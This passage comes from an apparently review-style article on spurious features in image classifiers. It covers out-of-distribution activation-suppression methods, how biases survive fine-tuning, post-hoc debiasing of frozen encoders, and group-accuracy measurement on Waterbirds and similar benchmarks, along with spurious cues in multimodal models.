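Dhamija and colleagues had already prevented this in 2018. Their "objectosphere" loss combines the uniform label with a penalty on the length of OOD activations, and adds a second penalty when a target image's activations are too short. In the digit experiment, the average lengths were 76.8 for digits and 2.2 for unfamiliar images, a ratio of 35. This was hardly better than the ratio of 33 achieved with the uniform label alone.

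### What happens to desirable features in OOD images?

In their supplement, Park and colleagues assume that activations split neatly into a desirable and an undesirable part, and that OOD images have no desirable part. They then set the undesirable part to zero and leave the desirable part unchanged, which is the result the analysis was meant to establish. Yet they present the analysis as free of assumptions, unlike the theory behind OAT.

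TAUFE's penalty pulls every activation towards zero in proportion to its size. If a feature for long legs responds to camels and also to giraffes among the OOD images, TAUFE weakens it. Only the loss on the target images counteracts this. TAUFE is less selective than OAT in one respect, because it also suppresses features that add equally to every class score and so have no effect on the prediction.

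*GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) provides some evidence that suppressing features inside the network can reduce accuracy. The method shortens artificial out-of-distribution (OOD) activation vectors. It makes these by shuffling each activation separately among the target images in a batch, so they contain the same values as real vectors but in meaningless combinations. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 95.12% with one artificial vector for every 200 real ones and 93.87% with equal numbers.

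The harm may be small with real OOD images. In one experiment, Park and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes at random as the target classes and used the other 990 as OOD data, which probably included classes similar to the targets. With the full training set, TAUFE still raised accuracy from 78.30% to 81.09%, slightly higher than when the OOD data were images of scenes (80.89%).

The network could also learn to output zeros for bedrooms as a group while still responding to beige behind a camel. The supplement contains a relevant test, although Park and colleagues ran it for another purpose. They trained CIFAR networks with scenes as OOD data and measured how well the networks' confidence separated target images from house numbers. The detection score fell from 92.20 to 92.17 on CIFAR-10 and from 83.31 to 82.03 on CIFAR-100. Suppressing activations on scenes evidently did not make the networks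 less confident about house numbers. We would expect lower confidence if it had removed many features common to both.

### Results for classification

Park and colleagues compared the methods on training sets of different sizes. In the smaller sets, they used as many OOD images as target images. The table shows some of the accuracies, averaged over five runs. The ImageNet pictures are 64 pixels wide.

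| Target data | OOD images | Training images | Ordinary | OAT | TAUFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 500 | 38.58% | 40.73% | 42.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 1,000 | 52.63% | 53.16% | 56.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | All | 94.22% | 94.61% | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 1,000 | 52.63% | 52.80% | 56.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | All | 94.22% | 94.38% | 94.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | All | 73.84% | 75.15% | 75.69% |
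| Ten ImageNet classes | Other ImageNet classes | 500 | 38.82% | 38.95% | 42.80% |

TAUFE had the highest accuracy in every classification experiment. The paper's reported improvement over OAT of up to 9.88% is relative. It comes from the last row, where accuracy rose from 38.95% to 42.80%, or 3.85 percentage points. With all the CIFAR-10 images, TAUFE's lead over OAT was 0.41 points with scenes and 0.07 points with house numbers, a difference of seven test pictures.

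The supplement reports standard deviations of at most 0.15 points for TAUFE on CIFAR-10, even with 500 training images. That would be surprisingly small if each run had drawn a new set of 500, so the runs may have all used the same images. If they did, the standard deviations understate the uncertainty.

The tuning also favours TAUFE in this comparison. Park and colleagues searched for the best value of TAUFE's λ but fixed OAT's α at 1, citing the original paper. Lee and colleagues had stressed that OAT depends on the balance between the two losses, so a similar search for α might have raised OAT's scores.

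The two papers' results differ most for CIFAR-10 with 2,500 training images:

| 2,500 CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary | OAT with house numbers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 65.44% | 68.56% | 3.12 points |
| Park and colleagues | 72.94% | 73.24% | 0.30 points |

The network that Park and colleagues trained without any OOD images scored higher than the earlier paper's best OAT result, which was 72.49% with tiny images. Much of OAT's original gain at this size may therefore have made up for a weak baseline. On CIFAR-100, the two papers found similar gains from house numbers, 0.41 and 0.39 points for 2,500 images. Their ImageNet results are not comparable because they used different classes.

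Wang and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy. When they used the uniform label with LSUN scenes, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 95.8% to 81.1%, whereas Park and colleagues saw a small gain from OAT with scenes. Pictures of textures and flowers lowered accuracy by similar amounts, but varied tiny images lowered it by only 0.4 points. Differences in the training procedure or the number of OOD images could explain the discrepancy. The choice between OAT and TAUFE can matter less than how the OOD images are used in training.

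### Boxes, localisation, few labels and attacks

Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to predict the corners of a bounding box around each bird or car. They scored it by the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area the two cover. TAUFE improved this score in all 36 comparisons, by 0.03 to 2.57 points. The largest gain was on 4,000 pictures of cars, from 86.54% to 89.11%. These networks output no class probabilities, so TAUFE's benefit cannot come only from making a classifier less overconfident.

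They also tested weakly supervised localisation, in which a network trained only on class labels has to find the object. The standard technique, class activation mapping, scores each location in the picture for the relevant class and draws a box around the highest-scoring region. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50%.

| Target data | OOD images | Training images | Ordinary | OAT | TAUFE |
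|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ImageNet | 2,000 | 54.45% | 55.24% | 59.68% |
| Birds | ImageNet | All | 64.02% | 64.91% | 65.56% |
| Cars | Scenes | 4,000 | 67.12% | 68.58% | 67.64% |
| Cars | Scenes | All | 70.54% | 71.66% | 71.62% |

Entanglement could matter more here than in classification. A carpet that adds equally to every class score does not change the predicted class, but it still shows up on the map for that class. This might explain TAUFE's lead of 4.4 points in the first row. Park and colleagues write that TAUFE was best in every setting with few training images, but in their results OAT did better for cars with 4,000 training images and scenes as OOD data.

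In semi-supervised learning, a network trains on a few labelled target images and many unlabelled ones. Park and colleagues added TAUFE to MixMatch, a method that guesses the missing labels, and used 25 labelled images per class. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 88.32% to 90.02% with house numbers as the OOD images and to 90.10% with scenes. CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 51.38% to 52.32% and 52.58%, respectively. They did not test OAT in this setting, so the results show that OOD images can help, but not that suppressing activations is the best way to use them.

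The gains under attack were smaller. Adversarial training alone gave 44.26% accuracy against PGD. Adding TAUFE raised this to 45.48% with scenes but only to 44.37% with house numbers, while clean accuracy rose by about 1.1 points in both cases. Park and colleagues did not test TAUFE with AutoAttack, under which most of OAT's gains against PGD had disappeared.

### Later methods that act on activations

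Most later work aims to detect OOD images and reports accuracy on the target classes only in passing. In *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) push OOD activations to be at right angles to every class's weights in the last layer. Their loss depends on the direction of the activations, not their length, so the network cannot lower it by shrinking them. They combined it with the uniform label and a loss that aligns target images with their class's weights. On CIFAR-100, the share of OOD images that the detector missed fell from 37.8% with the uniform label alone to 29.5%. But ImageNet accuracy was almost the same, at 76.10% compared with 76.04%, so better separation inside the network evidently does not necessarily improve classification.

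Abrahao objects to pushing all OOD activations to zero, because some of them resemble a target class and carry useful information about where that class ends. His method gives each one its own target length,

s² · a · r,

where s is its cosine with the nearest class average, r is the average length for target images and a is usually 0.2. An OOD activation that closely resembles a class keeps up to a fifth of the normal length, and one that resembles no class goes to zero. On CIFAR-10, a further term keeps target activations long, as in the objectosphere loss.

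Vision transformers, a newer type of network, usually rescale their activations just before the last layer, so that every image's list has about the same length. A length penalty applied after the rescaling has almost nothing to act on. Abrahao applied his penalty before the rescaling, but it did not improve detection in the transformer he tested. Park and colleagues tested only ResNets. Dhamija and colleagues observed that unfamiliar images tend to produce short activations even without special training, but *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that natural OOD images often produce longer ones than ImageNet pictures do. Pushing these longer activations to zero would then work against the network's existing tendency.

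Ye and colleagues avoid OOD images by shrinking the activations of background regions in the target images. The network can't learn a separate rule for bedrooms, because the background and the camel are in the same picture. Their heatmaps show less response to branches and flowers around birds and butterflies, but they report detection results, not accuracy. The method's weakness is that it identifies background as the regions where an already trained network gives the correct class a low probability (below 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other datasets). If the network has learned to associate sand with camels, it will give the sand behind a camel a high camel probability, and the method won't suppress it.

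## Do undesirable features survive fine-tuning on a new dataset?

When developers fine-tune a downloaded network, it may still rely on features it learned from the first dataset, even if they check their own images carefully for misleading backgrounds. Salman and colleagues tested this effect, called bias transfer, with features they planted in the first dataset and with features already there.

### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

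Their argument for why a bias might survive starts with a linear classifier. For an image x with label y (0 or 1), the gradient of the logistic loss is

(σ(w·x) − y) · x,

which is just the image multiplied by a number. Every training step therefore adds some multiple of a target image to the weights. The total change always lies in the span of the target images, meaning the set of all weighted sums of them. In any direction at right angles to the span, the weights keep their pre-trained values.

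Suppose an image consists of three numbers, for shape, brightness and the presence of a yellow circle. The pre-trained weights are (0.2, 0.5, 1.5), so the classifier relies mostly on the circle. The target data contain two images without circles, (1, 1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 1, 0) with label −1, and training lowers the squared error. The first image has a score of 0.7, which is 0.3 too low, so a step of size 0.1 adds 0.03 × (1, 1, 0) to the weights. Neither image can change the third weight, because the third number is 0 in both. Training ends at (1, 0, 1.5), which gives both images the right score. But adding a circle to the second image changes its score from −1 to +0.5, so the classifier mislabels it.

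Including circles in the target data does not always fix this. If both images contain a circle, as in (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), training ends at weights (1, −0.5, 0.5). The brightness and circle weights cancel in these images, but a circle in an image with zero brightness still adds 0.5 to the score. The circle has to vary separately from the other features. Adding (−1, 1, 1) with label −1 to the two original images would bring the circle's weight to zero.

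The argument applies less directly to real networks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so they probably span the whole input space. The first layer of a ResNet-18 processes patches of only 147 numbers, and a single photograph contains thousands of such patches. A weaker version is more plausible for deep networks. If the target images rarely activate a response, they provide little gradient to change it.

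### Planted and natural features

In the first experiment, Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. They trained a ResNet-18 on this modified dataset and adapted it to other datasets without the square. To measure the bias, they took test images that the network classified correctly and counted how many it got wrong after they added the square. The square could cause some errors just by covering part of the object, so they compared the count with that of a network pre-trained on unmarked pictures.

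On all the target datasets, the square caused more errors in the network that had seen it during pre-training. The effect appeared after retraining only the last layer and, to a lesser extent, after fine-tuning every layer. Marking more of the dogs made the original ImageNet network more sensitive to the square, but had no clear effect on the network after fine-tuning. A feature that occurs in only a few source images could therefore still cause errors after fine-tuning.

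The next experiment used photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The network first learned to tell dogs from cats using pictures in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of each animal, none containing people. A person in the picture still made the network much more likely to predict "dog", whether the researchers had retrained one layer or all of them.

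In the CelebA experiment, the researchers pre-trained a network to tell old faces from young ones. The pre-training data had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. They then fine-tuned the network on sets of 10,000 new faces that were 100%, 80% or 50% women, with equal numbers of old and young faces within each gender. The proportion of women affected which gender the network favoured, but in every case the gap in accuracy between men and women was larger than for a network pre-trained on balanced data.

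Salman and colleagues also looked for biases that ImageNet networks had acquired without anyone planting them. The yellow circles skewed the answers of CIFAR-10 networks fine-tuned from ImageNet, and so did a chain-like pattern that ImageNet networks associate with "chainlink fence". The chain-like pattern also affected networks fine-tuned to recognise birds, flowers, food and scenes. These overlays are more conspicuous than anything in an ordinary CIFAR-10 picture, so the experiment shows that the response survives fine-tuning, but not how many errors it causes in practice.

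### Last layer or all layers?

| Inherited feature | Feature in the target data | Last layer retrained | All layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Absent | Bias persists | Persists, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Equally common in every class | Partly persists | Removed |
| People with dogs | Absent | Persists | Persists |
| Gender as a sign of age | Present, but unrelated to age | Persists | Persists |
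| Yellow circle or chain pattern | No such class | Persists | Persists |

The span argument does not explain the second row, because the square was in the target data and varied independently of the class. The last layer's old weights cannot explain it either, since the researchers replaced that layer. The bias must have come from the frozen feature extractor.

Suppose the extractor has an activation equal to f + 0.8m, where f is +1 for a dog and −1 for anything else, and m is 1 if the square is present and 0 if not. If the square never appears in the target data, the best weight for this activation is 1, so adding a square raises the dog score by 0.8. If half the images in each class contain the square, the best weight falls to 0.86, and the square still adds 0.69. Reducing the weight further would also discard useful information about dogs. Full fine-tuning can change the 0.8 itself. The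 last layer alone could subtract the square's effect only if another activation responded to the square separately.

*SWiFT* (2025), which presents a method for reducing bias, reports similar evidence. In its experiments, retraining the last layer generally worked better than fine-tuning the whole network on rebalanced data, but sometimes gave poor accuracy, apparently because the extractor had not separated the core features from the biased ones. Full fine-tuning on rebalanced data gave inconsistent results, which fits the CelebA experiment better than the yellow-square one and suggests that a planted marker may be unusually easy to unlearn.

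How much of a bias survives full fine-tuning also depends on the network's design. Salman and colleagues used ResNet-18 for all their main experiments. When they repeated the yellow-square experiment with other designs, the bias again survived last-layer retraining, but every other design was more resistant than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning. Their results for full fine-tuning may therefore overstate the problem for other networks.

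### Can better fine-tuning data correct the bias?

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They pre-trained one ResNet-50 to classify faces by gender, which should give it strong gender features, and three others to detect hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes in CelebA. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without the attribute whom the network classifies as having it.

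For seven of the 11 attributes, the gender network ended up no more biased than the most biased of the other three networks. It was more biased than all three for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags. Inherited bias mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to learn than gender, and when there were few images. The choice of starting network no longer mattered with about 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags.

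The researchers also tried changing the fine-tuning data. In one test, they started from MoCo, a network pre-trained without labels. Women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The researchers then increased the share of women in the training images but left the test images unchanged. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random face with eye bags above a random face without them.

| Women among training faces with eye bags | AUC | False positive rate, women minus men |
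|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Raising the share to 30% removed about two fifths of the bias without lowering AUC. Giving more weight to existing images instead of collecting new ones helped less, narrowing the gap from −0.45 to −0.34 at 30%. With only 128 images, larger changes were necessary.

This experiment doesn't separate inherited bias from bias learned during fine-tuning. Most of the training faces with eye bags were men, so even a network that started without bias would have learned to associate eye bags with men. The improvement shows that fine-tuning data can reduce the total bias, which may be all a developer needs, but it doesn't show that the old features are gone.

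Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. This explains the yellow-square result, since full fine-tuning on balanced data removed the network's response to the square. Frozen layers cannot explain why the tennis-ball and MS-COCO biases survived full fine-tuning, but the content of the target data can. Every face in CelebA gives the network some information about gender, so changing the mix of faces changes what it learns about gender. Neither CIFAR-10 nor the second set of MS-COCO pictures offered a similar chance to correct the inherited responses.

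The CelebA age experiment is harder to reconcile with the optimistic view, because its target data were balanced and contained 10,000 faces. The results may differ because its network had already learned to judge age by gender, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned only gender and had to learn the new attribute from scratch. Wang and Russakovsky also searched for the best learning rate and weight decay, while Salman and colleagues used fixed settings.

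The results suggest that fine-tuning can correct a bias if the feature appears in the fine-tuning data, varies independently of the class, and comes from layers that training can change, though even then correction isn't guaranteed. The developer must also know which feature to include. For example, few people would think to add yellow circles to pictures of frogs and lorries.

### Does the type of pre-training matter?

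In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) measured how similar a network's activations were for pictures of different things, such as women and cars. They then ranked such pairs by similarity before and after fine-tuning and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Networks pre-trained with labels on a large dataset kept their old associations more than those pre-trained without labels. A high correlation need not mean bias, though. Stop signs look alike, so any good network will probably give them similar activations before and after fine-tuning.

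Pre-training without labels causes problems of its own. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on frozen networks to distinguish eight kinds of truck or 16 kinds of fish. CLIP relied partly on written logos to distinguish the trucks, and adding a logo to every truck picture reduced its accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two networks pre-trained on images alone, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people holding the fish. On a rebalanced set of fish pictures that all contained people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. A network pre-trained with labels was generally more stable.

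Kauffmann and colleagues asked a different question from Ranjit and colleagues, so their findings can both be true even though they seem to conflict. A network can start with worse associations than another and still lose many of them in fine-tuning. Kauffmann and colleagues also kept the extractor frozen, so their networks could not lose any.

Starting from a pre-trained network can even slightly reduce an undesirable feature. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) examined how much networks rely on where things are in a picture. The network pre-trained on ImageNet had some of this bias, but networks fine-tuned from it had slightly less than networks trained from scratch on the same target data. Pre-training on varied images may have given the fine-tuned networks better features to use instead.

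### Tests on newer systems

Many current systems connect a vision encoder to a language model so that users can ask questions about pictures. *SpurLens* (2025) tested whether spurious features in such a system come from the encoder. It trained linear classifiers on the encoder of Qwen2-VL to recognise objects, then compared their accuracy on pictures where the cues that usually accompany an object were strongest and pictures where they were weakest. The cues affected accuracy even without the language model, so the encoder was at least partly responsible. The size of the effect varied greatly between classes.

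Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether a more biased CLIP encoder produces a more biased system. They took ten CLIP networks with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias, such as by gender or skin tone. They connected each one to the same language model and trained only the connecting layers. They then calculated 28 correlations between the encoders' bias and the full systems' bias, using different measures, tasks and groups of people. None was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

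With ten networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also compared CLIP networks only with each other. If all ten passed on much the same bias, the correlation could be zero even though every system had inherited it. The researchers' explanation is that training the connection to a single language model makes the systems converge. The average similarity between the networks' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994, where 1 means identical. This could explain why the differences in bias disappeared, but the systems may have converged on a biased representation.

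Measuring the original bias is difficult too. Researchers examined 29 CLIP networks, and the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures containing guitars. A single score for an encoder may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will behave on a particular task.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examines a vision transformer pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet. An attention head is a component that determines which patches of the picture contribute to a calculation. Before fine-tuning, one head concentrated on the corner where hospitals print text in 123 of 200 chest X-rays, and attended much less to the lungs. After the researchers fine-tuned every layer on X-rays, the head still did this in 121 of the 123.

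Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that fine-tuning leaves a text-reading shortcut in place, but their other results do not show that the network's answers depend on it. Disabling this attention head and two others changed the diagnosis for 9.8% of the affected X-rays and 11.7% of the unaffected ones. They think other parts of the network carry the same information, but the text may instead have little influence on the diagnosis. The experiment is good evidence that an attention pattern can survive fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence that a bias did.

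### Debiasing a frozen encoder

Fine-tuning a large encoder takes a lot of compute, so several recent methods leave it frozen and correct its output. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra et al., 2026) tested these methods on UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars. In most training pictures, both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, match the type of car. In the hardest test pictures, both match the other type.

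An ordinary linear classifier on frozen CLIP features classified 38.71% of the hardest group correctly. PRISM, which asks a language model to guess the spurious features and then removes them, reduced this to 3.23%, or to 17.74% when it was given the correct spurious features. Mertia and colleagues found that the directions for background and object overlap considerably in CLIP's features (cosine similarity 0.58). They suggest that removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use, and that removing several directions can also destroy information about the class.

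Their own method does not need anyone to name the feature. It looks for pairs of training images that belong to different classes but have very similar activations. Among all pairs from different classes, 18.1% shared a background type or an object type. Among the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% did. The method learns a linear map that pushes these pairs apart and pulls together images of the same class that are far apart. A new linear classifier then uses the mapped features. The table shows accuracy on the hardest group in single runs:

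| Frozen encoder | No debiasing | Learned map |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.71% | 83.87% |
| SigLIP, also trained on images and text | 62.90% | 87.10% |
| DINOv3, trained on images alone | 80.65% | 83.87% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/62, so the group apparently contains 62 pictures, and DINOv3's gain is only two pictures. CLIP's gain is far too large to be chance.

Apart from a rescaling step, a linear map followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier on the original features. The frozen CLIP features must therefore have contained enough information to classify most of these cars correctly. Much of the original failure came from a last layer that gave the core features too little weight, as in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment with digits in the corner.

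*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) explains why the last layer relies more on features that vary widely, even if they are less reliable. Training favours small weights, either through an explicit penalty or as a side effect of gradient descent. If a feature has a spread of 5, a weight of 0.2 contributes 1 to the score, with a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04. A feature with a spread of 1 needs a weight of 1 to contribute the same amount, and its penalty is 25 times as large.

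Whitening rescales the activations and removes the correlations between them, so that every direction has the same spread. Holstege and colleagues proved a formula for its effect in a simple model with more noise features than images. If the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time and is five times as large as the core feature, then after whitening the core feature contributes about 0.97 and the spurious one 0.02. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks, and it doesn't require knowing what the spurious feature is. But it enlarges every direction that varies little, including noise, so it could make a faint spurious feature more influential.

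Stojnić and colleagues used a linear correction to make image encoders less sensitive to camera and compression traces. They added a layer to a frozen encoder and trained the layer so that a second classifier could no longer identify a picture's JPEG settings. This also made the encoders less sensitive to other traces, such as resizing, without harming ordinary object recognition. Accuracy on drawings and corrupted photographs often rose for the most sensitive encoders, such as CLIP, but sometimes fell for DINOv2, which was already less sensitive.

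Other methods try to find the biased features or groups automatically. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) remove the class information from an encoder's features and train a deliberately biased classifier on what remains. They use its predictions to guess which images belong to neglected groups, then train a corrected classifier with fewer than 0.01% of the model's parameters. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) examine a frozen network's mistakes on a separate set of labelled images. They suspect a concept such as "sand" if strengthening it would correct missed camels and weakening it would correct cows mistaken for camels. This method needs such mistakes, and a collection where every camel stands on sand and every cow on grass would provide very few.

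## How do undesirable features affect accuracy on changed images?

The test images researchers choose and the way they average the results strongly affect how much an undesirable feature seems to reduce accuracy on changed images.

### The four groups of Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land or water, to measure how much networks rely on backgrounds. Each bird is labelled "waterbird" or "landbird", and the background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, waterbirds on land, has 56 pictures, so the other three must have roughly the sizes in the table.

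A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The other three accuracies below are invented, but they are consistent with that average.

| Group | Training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 99% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 97% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 78% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 60% |

Weighting the groups by size gives an average accuracy of 97.3%. If the network misclassified every waterbird on land, the average would still be 96.6%. If the test set showed half of each kind of bird on each background, the same network would average 86.2%. Averages from different papers are therefore comparable only if their test sets have the same mix of groups.

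The real network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had apparently memorised many of the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues tried group DRO, a method that lowers the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% with the usual settings, and to 84.6% with a penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual. Ordinary training with the same strong penalty reached only 21.3% on the worst group, although its average was still 95.7%. When a network can't fit every picture, ordinary training leaves errors in the smallest group first, because that group barely affects the average loss. Group DRO avoids this, but somebody has to label the background of every training picture.

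Worst-group accuracy varies a lot between studies, even without debiasing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, list ordinary training at 72.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds, with the same 97.3% average that Sagawa and colleagues found. Worst-group accuracy can also be imprecise because some groups are very small. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 50% for that group has a standard error of almost 4 points. On the two-class Waterbirds task, a network that tends to predict "landbird" whatever the background will also have a low worst-group accuracy. The gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, 37 points in the table, is better evidence of reliance on the background.

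The measure also depends on which groups people think to define. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and most debiasing methods did noticeably worse. If a network has learned background features unrelated to the label (feature contamination), accuracy may be high in every group until the background changes to something new.

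Waterbirds may also be getting too easy for newer networks. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped it from an evaluation because DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer hardly seemed to learn the correlation. Whether a network learns it probably depends on how researchers use the network, since a small vision transformer that Li and colleagues trained on Waterbirds reached only 67.1% accuracy on the worst group.

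### When the cue appears without the object

Some failures fall outside any such grouping. A network might call a bird feeder a hummingbird even when there is no bird in the picture. ImageNet has no "bird feeder" class, so ordinary test accuracy can be excellent despite this. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough on its own to make the network predict the class. They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such features:

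1. Take an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and multiply each penultimate activation by its last-layer weight for a class, such as "hummingbird".
2. Use principal component analysis to find the main ways in which these products vary among the training pictures of that class. One component for hummingbirds corresponds to feeders, which are fully visible in 15% of the pictures.
3. For each of the top 128 components, start from a plain grey image and alter it to increase that component as much as possible. Keep the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigns to the class.
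4. Show a person each generated image and the five training pictures with the highest values. The person marks the component as spurious if they consistently show something other than the class.

After about 13 hours of labelling and a check by a second person, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. The researchers then collected web photographs that showed only the feature, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled them as the associated class. The classifiers labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees. The true number of harmful features is probably higher, because the search covered only ten components per class in a single network.

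Neuhaus and colleagues also proposed SpuFix, a repair that requires no retraining. It subtracts a marked component's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. SpuFix consistently reduced the reliance on harmful features and had almost no effect on test accuracy. Developers who check only accuracy on the ordinary test set therefore have little reason to make the repair, or even to suspect a problem.

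Later methods are designed to work without human inspection. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for spurious features in the relations between concepts inside a vision transformer, and its examples again include hummingbirds. For systems that answer questions about pictures, *SpurLens* uses a language model to suggest cues and an object detector to find them.

### Tests of multimodal models

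*SpurLens* starts with 32 suggested cues for each object, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and filters out unsuitable ones. The object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly they show each remaining cue. The researchers asked each model whether the object was present in the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs, and kept the cue that made the most difference. The table gives the share of "yes" answers on MS-COCO, the collection of everyday scenes. The first two columns are for photographs that contain the object, where "yes" is correct, and the last two are for photographs without it, where "yes" is a false alarm.

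| Model | Object, with cue | Object, no cue | No object, with cue | No object, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Every model recognised objects less often without the cue and reported absent objects more often with it. But picking the most influential cue after seeing the answers exaggerates these gaps. Even if a model recognised 88% of objects regardless of their surroundings, the largest of 20 independent differences would average more than 8 points by chance, with 100 photographs on each side. The researchers compared their gaps with a random baseline and found evidence of a real effect, but it is probably smaller than the 10 to 20 points in the table. The photographs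 without the cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual angle.

The newest model, Qwen3.5 (February 2026), had a smaller recognition gap than Qwen2-VL on MS-COCO but larger gaps on the other two collections. The four open models have 7 to 11 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the largest current systems.

The researchers tried five prompting strategies, including telling the model which cue was misleading, but none solved the problem. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the picture first cut its false alarms when the cue was present from 9.5% to 4.0%. However, its recognition of objects without the cue also fell, from 91.9% to 82.3%, so it was mostly just answering "yes" less often. The vision encoder on its own had an average gap of about 6 points, similar to the full Qwen2-VL model's gap on the same collection. Better instructions to the language model are therefore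 unlikely to be enough.

### Do larger models rely less on spurious features?

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public CLIP-type models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. These models classify a picture by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a sedan car", so they work without the fine-tuning that might correct what they inherited from pre-training. The table shows the rank correlations between two properties of a model and its results.

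| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

CelebA has one spurious feature (gender, for a task about hair colour) and UrbanCars has two (the background and a nearby object). On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when a car's surroundings matched its type, but only 0.16 when both cues pointed to the wrong type. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models get better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. With a different set of prompts, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, so it is fairer to call the relationship weak than to call size irrelevant.

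They also claim that scaling up can do harm. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average. But the differences ranged from a 48-point loss to a 35-point gain, with 12 gains and 13 losses. Their standard deviation is about 24 points, so the average drop could easily be due to chance. The evidence of harm is stronger for the SigLIP and SigLIP2 families, where moving from the "base" to the "large" size lowered the score in all five comparisons.

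Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on the similarly large but unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, although the models differed in other ways. Their results also include a closer comparison, between the filtered dataset DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered dataset of the same scale from the same source. Models trained on either averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although those trained on the filtered data were far better on ImageNet (77.3% against 54.0%). Filtering for general quality evidently doesn't always reduce reliance on spurious features.

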